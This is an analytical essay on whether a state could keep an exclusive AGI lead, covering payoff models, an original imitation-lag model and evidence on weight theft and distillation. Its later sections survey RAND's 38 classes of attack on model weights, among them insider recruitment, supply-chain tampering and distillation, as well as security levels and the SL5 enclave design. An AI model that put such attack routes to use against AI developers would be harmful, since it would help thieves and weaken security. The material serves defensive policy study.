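# Could a state that builds AGI alone keep its lead? Espionage, weight theft, distillation and imitation

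## What does a state hope to win by building AGI alone?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. A state can build AGI with other states or try to build it alone, and the choice depends a good deal on how long it would be the only state to have it. A lead is worth far more if it lasts ten years than if a rival's spies end it within ten weeks.

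Nobody has settled on a sharper definition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, lets each contributor define the term and identifies only a loose common core: a system that does valuable tasks at or above the human level, over a general range, with some autonomy. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets a higher bar: the system must do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The difference matters because a state can hope to win more with a more capable system. A system that matches a competent office worker is an economic asset, while one that outdoes the best scientists in every field might also be a weapon. Most people who expect AGI to decide contests between states think of it as a short step from superintelligence,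 meaning AI far better than any human at nearly everything.

Building such a system takes compute (the computing power used to train and run models) and algorithmic insights (the methods and design knowledge that training requires). Training produces a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, which are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. This is unusual for a strategic asset, because a stolen copy works as well as the original and the owner still has the original after the theft.

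A joint project is an AGI program that several states fund, govern and share. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes a single consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, while Forethought proposes a smaller US-led club of democracies. A solo program is one that a single state runs for itself. A member's outside option is whatever it could expect if it left the joint project, and it will leave if it rates that option highly enough.

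### Why AGI looks like a winner-take-all prize

The standard term for the idea that one winner could take everything is "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes Bostrom's definition of it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". According to an EA Forum encyclopedia entry (2020), the advantage depends on the gap between its holder and everyone else, so technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

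Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it will speed up its own development (an "intelligence explosion") and soon lead to superintelligence. The leading state would then have, in effect, billions of automated scientists and engineers, and could advance through decades of military technology in a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground campaign. The coalition lost 292 dead, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could make a war as lopsided. It could also defeat nuclear deterrence, he thinks, by providing better sensors to find submarines, swarms of tiny drones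 to sabotage missile forces, and large numbers of interceptors to stop any missiles that were still launched. If the intelligence explosion is fast enough, he considers it plausible that a lead of only months would suffice.

Aschenbrenner uses two further arguments to get from this forecast to a policy. He argues that a comfortable lead is good for safety, because a leader two years ahead could stop for six months to check that its systems are under control, which a leader two months ahead could not do. He also distrusts treaties, because he thinks any government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to sign a safety agreement will also see what it could gain by breaking out of it. He therefore expects such agreements to be unstable when they matter most.

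Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies led by the United States to win, so the essay argues more for beating China than for any one state going it alone. But its reasoning also applies to a single state, because if being first is worth that much, an ally has reason to want it too. Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake in the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. He founded an investment firm focused on AGI, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that the fund rested on the same thesis as the essay.

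The top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it described as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the secretary of defense give AI supplies a priority rating in the defence procurement system. A few months earlier, Aschenbrenner (2024) had predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

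The comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests a race that one country wins, followed by a period in which only that country has the weapon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the case for it from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and someone else is racing or is likely to. The argument depends heavily on competitors not controlling AGI too.

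### Two parts of the payoff

What a state stands to gain from AGI comes in two parts, and advocates of racing often run them together.

Some of the benefits a state hopes to win come from having AGI at all. Automated labour could speed up economic growth, find cures for diseases and improve how a government makes decisions. A country keeps most of these benefits when its rival also gets AGI, much as it keeps the benefits of electricity when its neighbours have power stations. The other benefits are the exclusive prize, which lasts only while no rival has an equal system. They include the ability to disarm a rival without fear of retaliation.

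A temporary lead can become a lasting advantage, and the time a state needs to make this happen is its conversion time. A state that has AGI to itself for a year, for example, might use that year to win customers, tie up chip supplies or build weapons that still give it an edge after its rival catches up. Much of the disagreement about solo programs is over whether conversion takes months or decades.

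Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call the contest to build AGI a race if AGI offered no decisive advantage. Countries do not race for gross domestic product, they argue, and one that falls behind on ordinary growth can catch up in time. They also set out the case for racing as a table of payoffs for two states. If neither races, each gets 3. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is therefore better whatever the other state does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. They warn that only the ordering of the payoffs matters. Against a rival that holds back, the only incentive to race is that building AGI alone is worth more to a state than mutual restraint.

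Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the table. They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both states race, because a race is dangerous, and lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because the winner might not get a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true in the strict sense, since racing and holding back now tie at 3 against a restrained rival. But against a rival that races, racing still yields 1 and holding back yields 0. So without the exclusive prize, a state is no longer tempted to exploit a cautious rival, but it still has reason to fear a reckless one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum address that fear separately, by arguing that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

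Their table compares racing with restraint, but leaving a joint project is a slightly different choice. A member that stays is still helping to build AGI. If the project works, that member can expect a share of the ordinary benefits and of any lead over outsiders. Forethought wants an international project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI development, partly so that it has room to slow down at dangerous moments. By staying, the member gives up sole possession of AGI. According to Forethought, even the United States would forgo cost-sharing, foreign talent and guaranteed access to the most advanced chips if it left, and its former partners could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or build a rival program. A government would accept those losses and risks only if it expected a solo program to give it something that partners would otherwise share or block. The obvious candidate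 is the advantage of having AGI alone.

### Four ways the exclusive part ends

A rival can steal the model's weights and, with enough chips, run the model without paying to train it. Aschenbrenner writes that "an AI model is just a large file of numbers on a server," and compares its theft to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos.

A rival can also steal algorithmic insights, through documents, code or people who change jobs. It would still have to train its own model, but it could then train the next one too. In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged that stolen algorithmic secrets would help China as much as a computing cluster ten or more times larger, and he thought the failure to protect them was the most likely way for China to stay competitive. He wrote that thousands of people at the leading companies had access to the most important secrets at the time.

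Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, needs no break-in. A rival only has to put many questions to the leader's model and collect the answers. A leader that sells access to its model is therefore exposed to distillation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that companies have already faced accusations of it. A state that kept its AGI entirely to itself would be much safer from distillation, but it would earn nothing from customers.

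Finally, a rival may catch up using its own researchers and chips. Even then, it benefits from the leader having shown that AGI can be built. Aschenbrenner's example is Google, which looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was putting up "a very serious fight" a year and a half later.

The time between one developer's reaching a capability and a rival's having it too, by whatever route, is the imitation lag. The quickest open route sets it. A government that makes its weights impossible to steal gains little if its rival can work the methods out for itself in the same few months. (Sabotage is a different matter. A rival that wrecks the leader's data centres ends the lead without acquiring anything.)

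### The argument for staying, premise by premise

These pieces fit together into an argument that a member state should stay in a joint project:

1. The main reason to leave a joint project is the exclusive prize.
2. The exclusive prize lasts only as long as the imitation lag.
3. The imitation lag is short.
4. So a state that leaves gains little by it.

Each step has its critics.

Premise 1 can fail because governments have other reasons to leave an international project. Forethought concedes that such a project would probably be more bureaucratic than a national one and so might fall behind its competitors. A member could therefore leave because it thinks its partners are slow. It could also leave because it expects another member to leave first.

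The political scientist James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, questions whether the prize is as big as premise 1 suggests. He argues that AGI would give no state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared nuclear rival's weapons in a single strike, or a perfect defence against them. The task is too complex, nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender has cheap countermeasures such as decoys and systems cut off from any network. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If Fearon is right, leaving gains little whether the lag is short or long, and the conclusion holds without premises 2 and 3. But Karl Mueller, in the same volume, points out that governments act on what they believe about AGI. A leader convinced that the prize is total may therefore leave to pursue it even if it does not exist.

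Aschenbrenner's claim about months counts against premise 2. If conversion time is shorter than the imitation lag, the winner locks in its advantage before the rival catches up. How likely this is depends heavily on the speed of progress. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

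Measurements bear on Premise 3, but whether it holds also depends partly on how well a state chooses to protect its work. Aschenbrenner accepts that, with security as poor as it was in 2024, any American lead could vanish overnight, but he concludes, contrary to the argument above, that the laboratories should be locked down. He thinks this can be done because perhaps only dozens of people need the key details of a given breakthrough. He also reports one security expert's view that only something like a government project could bring the odds of China's stealing AGI weights down to single digits. A state's solo program might therefore leak more slowly than the companies do, in which case lags measured on company models would understate how long its lead could last.

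The remaining objections are to the conclusions people want to draw from the premises, not to the premises themselves. Even if leaving a joint project gains states little, they may not stay, and the race may not calm down. A leader that expects theft may hurry to use its lead before losing it, and a laggard may join a race it would otherwise have sat out if it thinks it can steal its way to the front. Outsiders can also copy the joint project, and Forethought warns that involving more parties could make its secrets harder to keep. A short imitation lag therefore lowers the value of staying as well as the value of leaving, and the argument works only if it lowers the value of leaving more.

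## How does a shorter imitation lag change the choice to leave?

The payoff tables of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a first idea of what happens when the prize shrinks. Each number below is what a state gets from its own choice (the row), given what the other state does (the column). Their first table sets out the case for racing:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
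| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Their revised table allows for the dangers of a race and for doubts about the prize:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Theft and distillation account for only part of the drop from 4 to 3, which reflects a smaller prize. The main argument for the drop is that AI may improve gradually, so that no single step gives a decisive advantage. A state at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, for example, but not one at level 29. The leader would then need a large lead, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why large leads are hard to get. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. A rival can steal the leader's weights or attack its data centres. If progress is extremely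 fast, the leader may lose control of its own systems and with it any advantage. They mention distillation only in half a sentence and a footnote. They call none of these reasons conclusive and lower the benefits of racing only "modestly". Because only the order of their payoffs matters, the share of the drop due to theft can't be calculated.

Their final conclusion doesn't depend on the smaller prize. In the last table, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. Each state then prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma or stag hunt. This would be true even if the payoff for racing alone were still 4.

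Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also arrive at a trust dilemma, but without reducing the value of winning. They accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and argue that a race for it would therefore raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. A state could decide against racing because of these dangers or because it expects that it would soon have to share what it won, and only the second reason depends on the imitation lag.

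### What prize do other models assume?

Several other models of the race describe the prize with a single number, which nothing can reduce once somebody has won.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the "winner's advantage". W can range from 0 to 1, but their figures use only 0.7 and 1, and at 1 the winner takes everything. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins.

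A smaller W makes a pause easier to sustain, and Roussel and colleagues give a formula for how much easier. Take two evenly matched states that are fairly sure what building superintelligence requires. With W at 1, each will pause if the other does, provided that a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. With W at 0.7, that threshold falls to about 0.8. But the race in this model stops as soon as one state has superintelligence, so the loser never builds or steals its own. Roussel and colleagues list this among the model's limitations.

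Two papers that treat AGI as an investment divide its value between a leader and a follower. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets the follower's share, S, at about zero, on the grounds that the winner takes all. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) uses the same kind of split and gives a formula for how valuable AGI must be before anyone will pay to get there first:

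threshold = I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

If the follower gets nothing, the threshold is I/π, where I is the cost of the investment and π is the chance that the AGI turns out to be safe. The cost of a disaster drops out because the leader and the follower both bear it. The threshold doubles if the follower gets a quarter of the value, and is ten times as high if the follower gets 45%. It grows without limit as the share approaches one half, at which point no value is high enough to make being first worth the cost. Quick imitation could raise the follower's share, so the assumption that the follower gets nothing (S = 0) matters a great deal.

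*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes in a footnote that the first superintelligence can block or defeat any later one, which rules out imitation. The post argues that if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% risk of doom is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt. By the same arithmetic, halving the value of victory would lower that threshold to about 5%.

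A model from the research organisation RAND leaves more room for a follower. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the country that develops AGI first a payoff of A, and the other country a payoff of B for adopting AGI later. Each country chooses whether to accelerate, which means taking less care over risks in order to go faster. A country that does not accelerate has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that does. If either accelerates, both bear a cost for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if

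(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > the cost of the added danger

If the cost is higher than that, mutual caution becomes stable, though mutual acceleration remains stable too. Anything that brings AGI to the second country sooner should raise B and so make a prisoner's dilemma less likely. But A and B are lump sums, and the model has no rule for how they change when the lag falls from four years to four months.

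### A model in which the prize runs out

The model below links the imitation lag to the choice to leave. It is an original illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented, so only the pattern they produce matters.

Suppose a state leaves a joint project and competes with its strongest rival, which may be the project it has just left. From the month in which one of them first has AGI, the state receives a monthly value that depends on who has it:

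- v if only this state has AGI;
- s if both have it;
- l if only the rival has it.

Having AGI alone is best and being without it is worst, so v > s > l. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) similarly assume that each of two competing firms earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The exclusive prize is v − s per month of sole possession. A state that loses the race gives up s − l per month until it catches up.

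The model also assumes that the state wins the race with probability p and discounts the future at a monthly rate r, so a benefit next month is worth slightly less than the same benefit today. The leak rate h is the chance each month that whoever is behind catches up, which makes the average imitation lag 1/h months. Going alone costs the state c more than the joint project would have.

A leak rate sets only the average lag, so the actual lag can be much shorter or longer. At a leak rate of 0.25 a month, the average lag is four months, but the leader has a 37% chance of still being alone after four months and a 5% chance after a year. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same kind of rate for the risk of an AI catastrophe. A risk of 1% a month adds up to a probability of about 11% over a year, not 12%, because the catastrophe can happen only once.

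The value of leaving then follows in three steps.

If the state wins, it receives at least s every month from then on, which is worth s/r today. It also receives an extra v − s a month until the rival catches up. The chance that this extra is still coming in after t months is e^(−ht), and discounting multiplies its value by e^(−rt), so over all months the extra is worth (v − s)/(r + h) today. The leak rate therefore works like a higher discount rate, so a state that expects to lose its monopoly should value it as an impatient state would. Fudenberg and Koh discount future profits in the same way, but for the risk of a disaster that ends everyone's profits.

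If the state instead loses, it goes without s − l a month until it catches up, so its total is s/r − (s − l)/(r + h).

Weighting the two cases by their probabilities and subtracting the cost gives:

**value of leaving = s/r + [p(v − s) − (1 − p)(s − l)] / (r + h) − c**

The imitation lag appears only in the middle term. A shorter lag makes leaving less attractive if the part in square brackets is positive, and more attractive if it is negative.

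### Strong states and weak states

Suppose having AGI alone is worth 10 a month, sharing it is worth 4, and not having it is worth 0. The discount rate is 1% a month, and going alone costs 60. Staying in the joint project is worth 380, which one could read as the value of shared AGI (4/0.01 = 400) minus 20 for the member's share of the costs. Leaving is worth 340 (400 minus 60) plus or minus the middle term.

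For a strong state, with a 70% chance of winning, the term in square brackets is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3. If the average lag is 48 months, the middle term is about 97 and leaving is worth about 437, so the state should leave. If the lag is four months, the middle term is about 12 and leaving is worth about 352, so the state should stay. The state should leave only if the lag is longer than about 15 months.

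For a weak state with a 20% chance of winning, the value in the square brackets is −2. Leaving is worth about 275 to it with a 48-month lag and about 332 with a four-month lag, because it will probably lose the race, and losing does it less harm when it can soon copy the winner.

These are the values of leaving in the illustrative model, to be compared with 380 for staying:

| Average imitation lag | Certain to win | 70% chance of winning | 20% chance of winning |
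|---|---|---|---|
| 48 months | 535 | 437 | 275 |
| 24 months | 456 | 398 | 301 |
| 12 months | 404 | 372 | 319 |
| 4 months | 363 | 352 | 332 |

All three columns move towards 340 as the lag gets shorter, because it matters less who wins. With these numbers, even a state that is certain to win should stay if the lag is below about seven months. A state with a 40% chance of winning gets 340 from leaving whatever the lag is, because its expected gain from winning equals its expected loss from losing.

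Leaks therefore deter strong states from leaving and reassure weak ones. The weak state in the table stays in every case, but a shorter lag improves its bargaining position inside the project. The strong state's outside option is worth about 160 more than the weak state's with a 48-month lag, but only about 20 more with a four-month lag. A strong member's threat to leave unless it gets its way is much less convincing when the lag is short.

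A shorter lag can also change the weak state's decision if the terms of the joint project are bad for it. Suppose staying is worth only 320 to the weak state, perhaps because its partners keep most of the benefits. Leaving is worth 275 with a 48-month lag, so it stays, but 332 with a four-month lag, so it leaves. Its decision changes at a lag of about 11 months.

Quick imitation removes the exclusive prize, but that doesn't always make staying the better choice. The state must still compare the joint project with paying for its own program and getting AGI at about the same time as everyone else. In the example, staying is better because going alone is expensive. If the extra cost were 10 instead of 60, leaving would be worth at least 390 to the strong state at any lag, and it would always leave. The same could happen if the joint project were so slow or bureaucratic that staying was worth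 less than 340. A government considering leaving should therefore examine costs and management as closely as espionage.

Gan models the extreme case of no lag, for AI companies rather than states. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of getting it. If every lab publishes its capability findings at once, none can get ahead. Each then has a one-in-three chance of the prize whatever it does, so the contest disappears. If publication is delayed, the lab that made the findings has a head start for that long, and part of the contest returns. This supports the idea that the exclusive prize depends on the lag. But Gan's labs all publish willingly, while a state that loses its weights to spies gets nothing in return. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings too.

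The illustrative numbers also show how much the other models depend on an unstated lag. With a 48-month lag, the winner gets about 595 before costs and the loser about 270, or 45% as much. In the terms used by Roussel and colleagues, W is about 0.55. With a four-month lag, the loser gets 91% as much as the winner, and W is about 0.09. W would reach 0.7, the lower of the two values in their figures, only if the average lag were nearly eight years, and it would reach 1 only if the monopoly lasted for ever.

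The RAND condition is just as sensitive to the lag. The gap between the winner and the loser, which Abraham and colleagues call A − B, is about 324 with a 48-month lag and about 38 with a four-month lag. Suppose a cautious country has a 20% chance of beating one that accelerates. The gain from accelerating is then about 97 with the long lag and about 12 with the short one. If both countries put the added danger at 50, they are in a prisoner's dilemma only with the long lag.

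### Several leaks at once

Suppose a rival has three independent routes to the leader's capability, which would take 24, 12 and 8 months on average if each were the only one. The leader stays alone only while all three fail, so the chance of its still being alone is the three separate chances multiplied together. When each chance has the form e^(−ht), multiplying them means adding the leak rates:

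1/24 + 1/12 + 1/8 = 1/4

The average lag is therefore four months, half what it would be with the fastest route alone. It is shorter because the rival can use whichever route works first, and sometimes that is a route that is slower on average.

Closing a single route has little effect. Completely closing the slowest route raises the average lag from 4 months to 4.8, and completely closing the fastest raises it to 8. For the strong state in the example, the value of leaving rises from about 352 to 354 in the first case and 362 in the second, still well below the 380 it gets by staying.

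Closing two routes helps only if they are the two faster ones, which leaves a 24-month lag and makes leaving worth about 398. Closing any other pair leaves a lag of 12 months or less, and the state should still stay. Closing the two faster routes is worthwhile only if the security measures reduce the value of leaving by less than about 18, since a larger reduction would bring it back below 380.

Better protection of the weights can therefore make a solo program worthwhile only if the other routes are already slow.

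The sum assumes that the routes are independent, but they may not be. One spy might take both the weights and the training code, and one security program might stop both thefts. If the routes tend to succeed or fail together, the average lag in the example is between four and eight months. One route can also speed up another, as when stolen methods accelerate a rival's own research, and the lag could then be shorter than four months.

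### Where the simplifications matter

The model assumes that each month of sole possession is equally valuable and that the whole advantage disappears when the rival catches up. This probably makes leaving look worse than it is, because a leader might do something in its first few months that still benefits it years later, which is the question of conversion time. Gan's model includes a simple version of this lasting benefit, since a head start raises a lab's chance of winning a prize that the winner then keeps. A lab one year ahead of two equally placed rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

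The assumption that imitation brings full parity is also doubtful, because the leader can keep improving its AI after it reaches AGI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind, distinguishes two measures of a lead. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. If the leader keeps working, it may already have something better by the time the follower reaches AGI, and part of the exclusive prize would then outlast the imitation lag. A rival that stole a model but had too few chips to run it widely would not really have caught up either, so the effective lag would be longer than the time it took to steal the file.

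The model applies the same leak rate to both sides, so each state copies the other equally quickly. A state with tight security and good spies could copy its rival faster than its rival copies it. Suppose the strong state keeps its lead for 48 months on average when it wins, but needs only four months to catch up when it loses. Leaving is then worth about 472, compared with 437 when the lag is 48 months in both directions. The time one country takes to catch up with another may therefore be a poor guide to how long the other would take if their positions were reversed.

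In the model, a state's chance of winning the race doesn't depend on how much leaks. In reality, rivals can copy each other before AGI as well as after it. Copying before AGI would tend to even out the chances, making a strong state less likely to win and a weak one more likely. That would give the strong state another reason to stay.

The model also leaves out the risk of catastrophe, which is the main basis for the arguments of Roussel and colleagues and of Katzke and Futerman. If a solo program were more dangerous than a joint one, leaving would be worth less at every lag.

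Staying is worth 380 however short the lag is, on the assumption that the joint project itself never leaks. With a four-month lag, the strong state is better off staying by about 28, so it would leave only if leaks reduced the joint project's value by more than that.

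## Could a rival state steal the model weights?

Nobody knows how often model weights are stolen, but there is evidence on how hard the theft would be, how well developers guard against it and whether anyone has succeeded.

Weights are an unusual secret because a single file holds the results of so much work. RAND (2024), in a study led by Sella Nevo, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By contrast, RAND estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words.

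The owner also has to keep the weights in constant use. A government can leave missile blueprints in a safe, but a model does nothing until somebody loads its weights onto chips, usually in many machines at once. Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but the chips must work on unencrypted numbers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes the chips an attractive target. A developer that sells access to its model also has to connect those machines, directly or indirectly, to the internet.

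RAND considers model weights easier to protect than most of a developer's other secrets, for two reasons. First, frontier weights take up terabytes, so a thief needs time to copy them and may attract attention. A model's design is much smaller, and an engineer could memorize it. Second, most employees never need to read the weights themselves. They only need to query the model, and a developer can build an interface that allows this without letting anyone copy the weights.

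### What could the most capable attackers do?

Nevo and his colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six information security specialists in government national security jobs. They also searched the published literature for ways of stealing weights. They listed an attack if it had already worked against a real digital system, if several experts vouched for cases that were not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

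The list has 38 kinds of attack in nine classes. Four of the classes are familiar from ordinary cybersecurity: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing security altogether, for example by finding a less protected copy. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation. The other four are eavesdropping on equipment or reaching isolated networks, physical entry, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. A developer has to defend against all nine, because strong protection against hackers won't stop a bribed employee.

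The experts then helped to score how feasible each attack would be for five levels of attacker, and RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) to match:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
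| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations, which the top states can run more than 100 times a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

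Eight of the 38 attacks are probably beyond the first three levels of attacker but feasible for states. A company that has worried only about criminals may not have considered them.

The scores are rough estimates of the centre of expert opinion, not calculated averages. They assume that the victim is an ordinary technology company with basic security. Each score is for a single operation, so an attacker that keeps trying has a better chance of success than the score indicates.

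The experts disagreed most about defending against the top states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder those states. RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" stop the attackers each level is meant to stop, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

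### How well do developers guard their weights?

Developers have said little in public about which level they have reached. The best available estimate comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies on protection against states. In a May 2025 talk (Thiergart 2025, *Security*), she put most frontier labs at about the end of SL2 and the start of SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said that researchers at some labs still kept weights on their own laptops, which even SL2 forbids. The estimate is a personal judgement based on her dealings with the companies. Her job is to persuade people that they need better security, but she is better placed than most outsiders to know.

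If she was right, the typical lab in 2025 was roughly ready for criminals but two levels short of the security needed against a top-priority state operation. Security may well have improved since then, but as of March 2026 the task force aimed to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so it did not think anyone had reached that level yet.

In April 2026 a group of US senators wrote to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to ask whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The senators also asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights and how that number had changed, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026).

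Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, was blunter at a House hearing in 2026. According to Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, he said the United States is "not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if China's ruling party decides to steal them. This is an outside observer's opinion, but it fits Thiergart's estimate.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

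There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state stealing the weights of a closed frontier model, meaning one whose developer doesn't release the weights. The Reuters journalist Alper reported in autumn 2026, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases of weight theft of any kind are known. Alper also reported that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, who warned that China could wipe out the American lead with a single click, had written to five companies asking for data on every known attempt to get at their weights.

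RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled. One was a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023, and the other was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. These cases are weak evidence of what states can do, because both models ended up on the open internet, and a spy agency would keep a stolen model secret.

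Material other than the weights also leaks. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reported that a member of Congress wrote to Anthropic in April 2026 about leaks of its source code, the program that people write to build and run a model. Source code does not contain the weights.

The official warnings of 2026 are mostly about distillation. The joint US advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses six Chinese companies of collecting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. None of the five main findings in its report is about stolen weights, though the report also has a classified annex.

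The absence of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by advanced attackers also go unnoticed for years. A state that stole a model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and the company it stole from might too.

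The distillation campaigns, however, are weak evidence that the Chinese companies don't have stolen weights. The three agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, and companies that had a model's weights would have less need to collect its answers. An intelligence service could still have a stolen copy that it hasn't shared.

The record also provides little evidence about the risk to a solo program. If a state kept its AGI to itself, rivals could no longer distil it, so they would have more reason to steal the weights and to give the theft the kind of priority that SL5 assumes.

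### What would it take to stop a determined state?

The most detailed plan for preventing weight theft is the SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a first draft dated March 2026. The acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. The standard addresses an attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, a state's infrastructure, and skills years ahead of anything publicly known.

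Their design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and every machine that uses them directly. Each enclave stays within one building and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. Researchers elsewhere on the network can send the model questions and get answers, but hardware at the enclave's edge limits how much data can leave.

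This limit on outgoing data is there in case every other defence fails. It works because the model's weights are far larger than its answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out 10 kilobytes a second. A thief who had beaten every other defence and used the whole connection unnoticed would need more than six years to extract the weights.

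A limit of ten kilobytes a second also restricts how much the lab can use the model. It allows roughly 1,700 words of text a second, enough for about 30 copies of the model writing 50 words a second each. A lab that wanted thousands of copies working as researchers would need to raise the limit or have each copy send less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest doing more of the processing inside the enclave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. They don't set a specific limit, which would depend on the size of the model and the threat.

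The buildings follow rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle highly classified material. They have shielding against stray radio signals, no wireless devices and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort. The developer vets its staff at five levels of strictness and rescreens the most trusted group every 13 months.

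All this would slow the work down in several ways:

- The network has no public connection, so a developer could not serve customers from it. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less once a lab's models are worth more for automating its own research than as a product. It would also matter less to a state that had no wish to sell.
- Training one model across several sites might become impossible. One speculative workaround is to carry updates between sites every day on encrypted drives.
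- Programmers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, though they could experiment more freely elsewhere on the network.
- Data from outside would have to wait in isolation for screening, and nobody yet knows how to screen it reliably against a sophisticated attacker.
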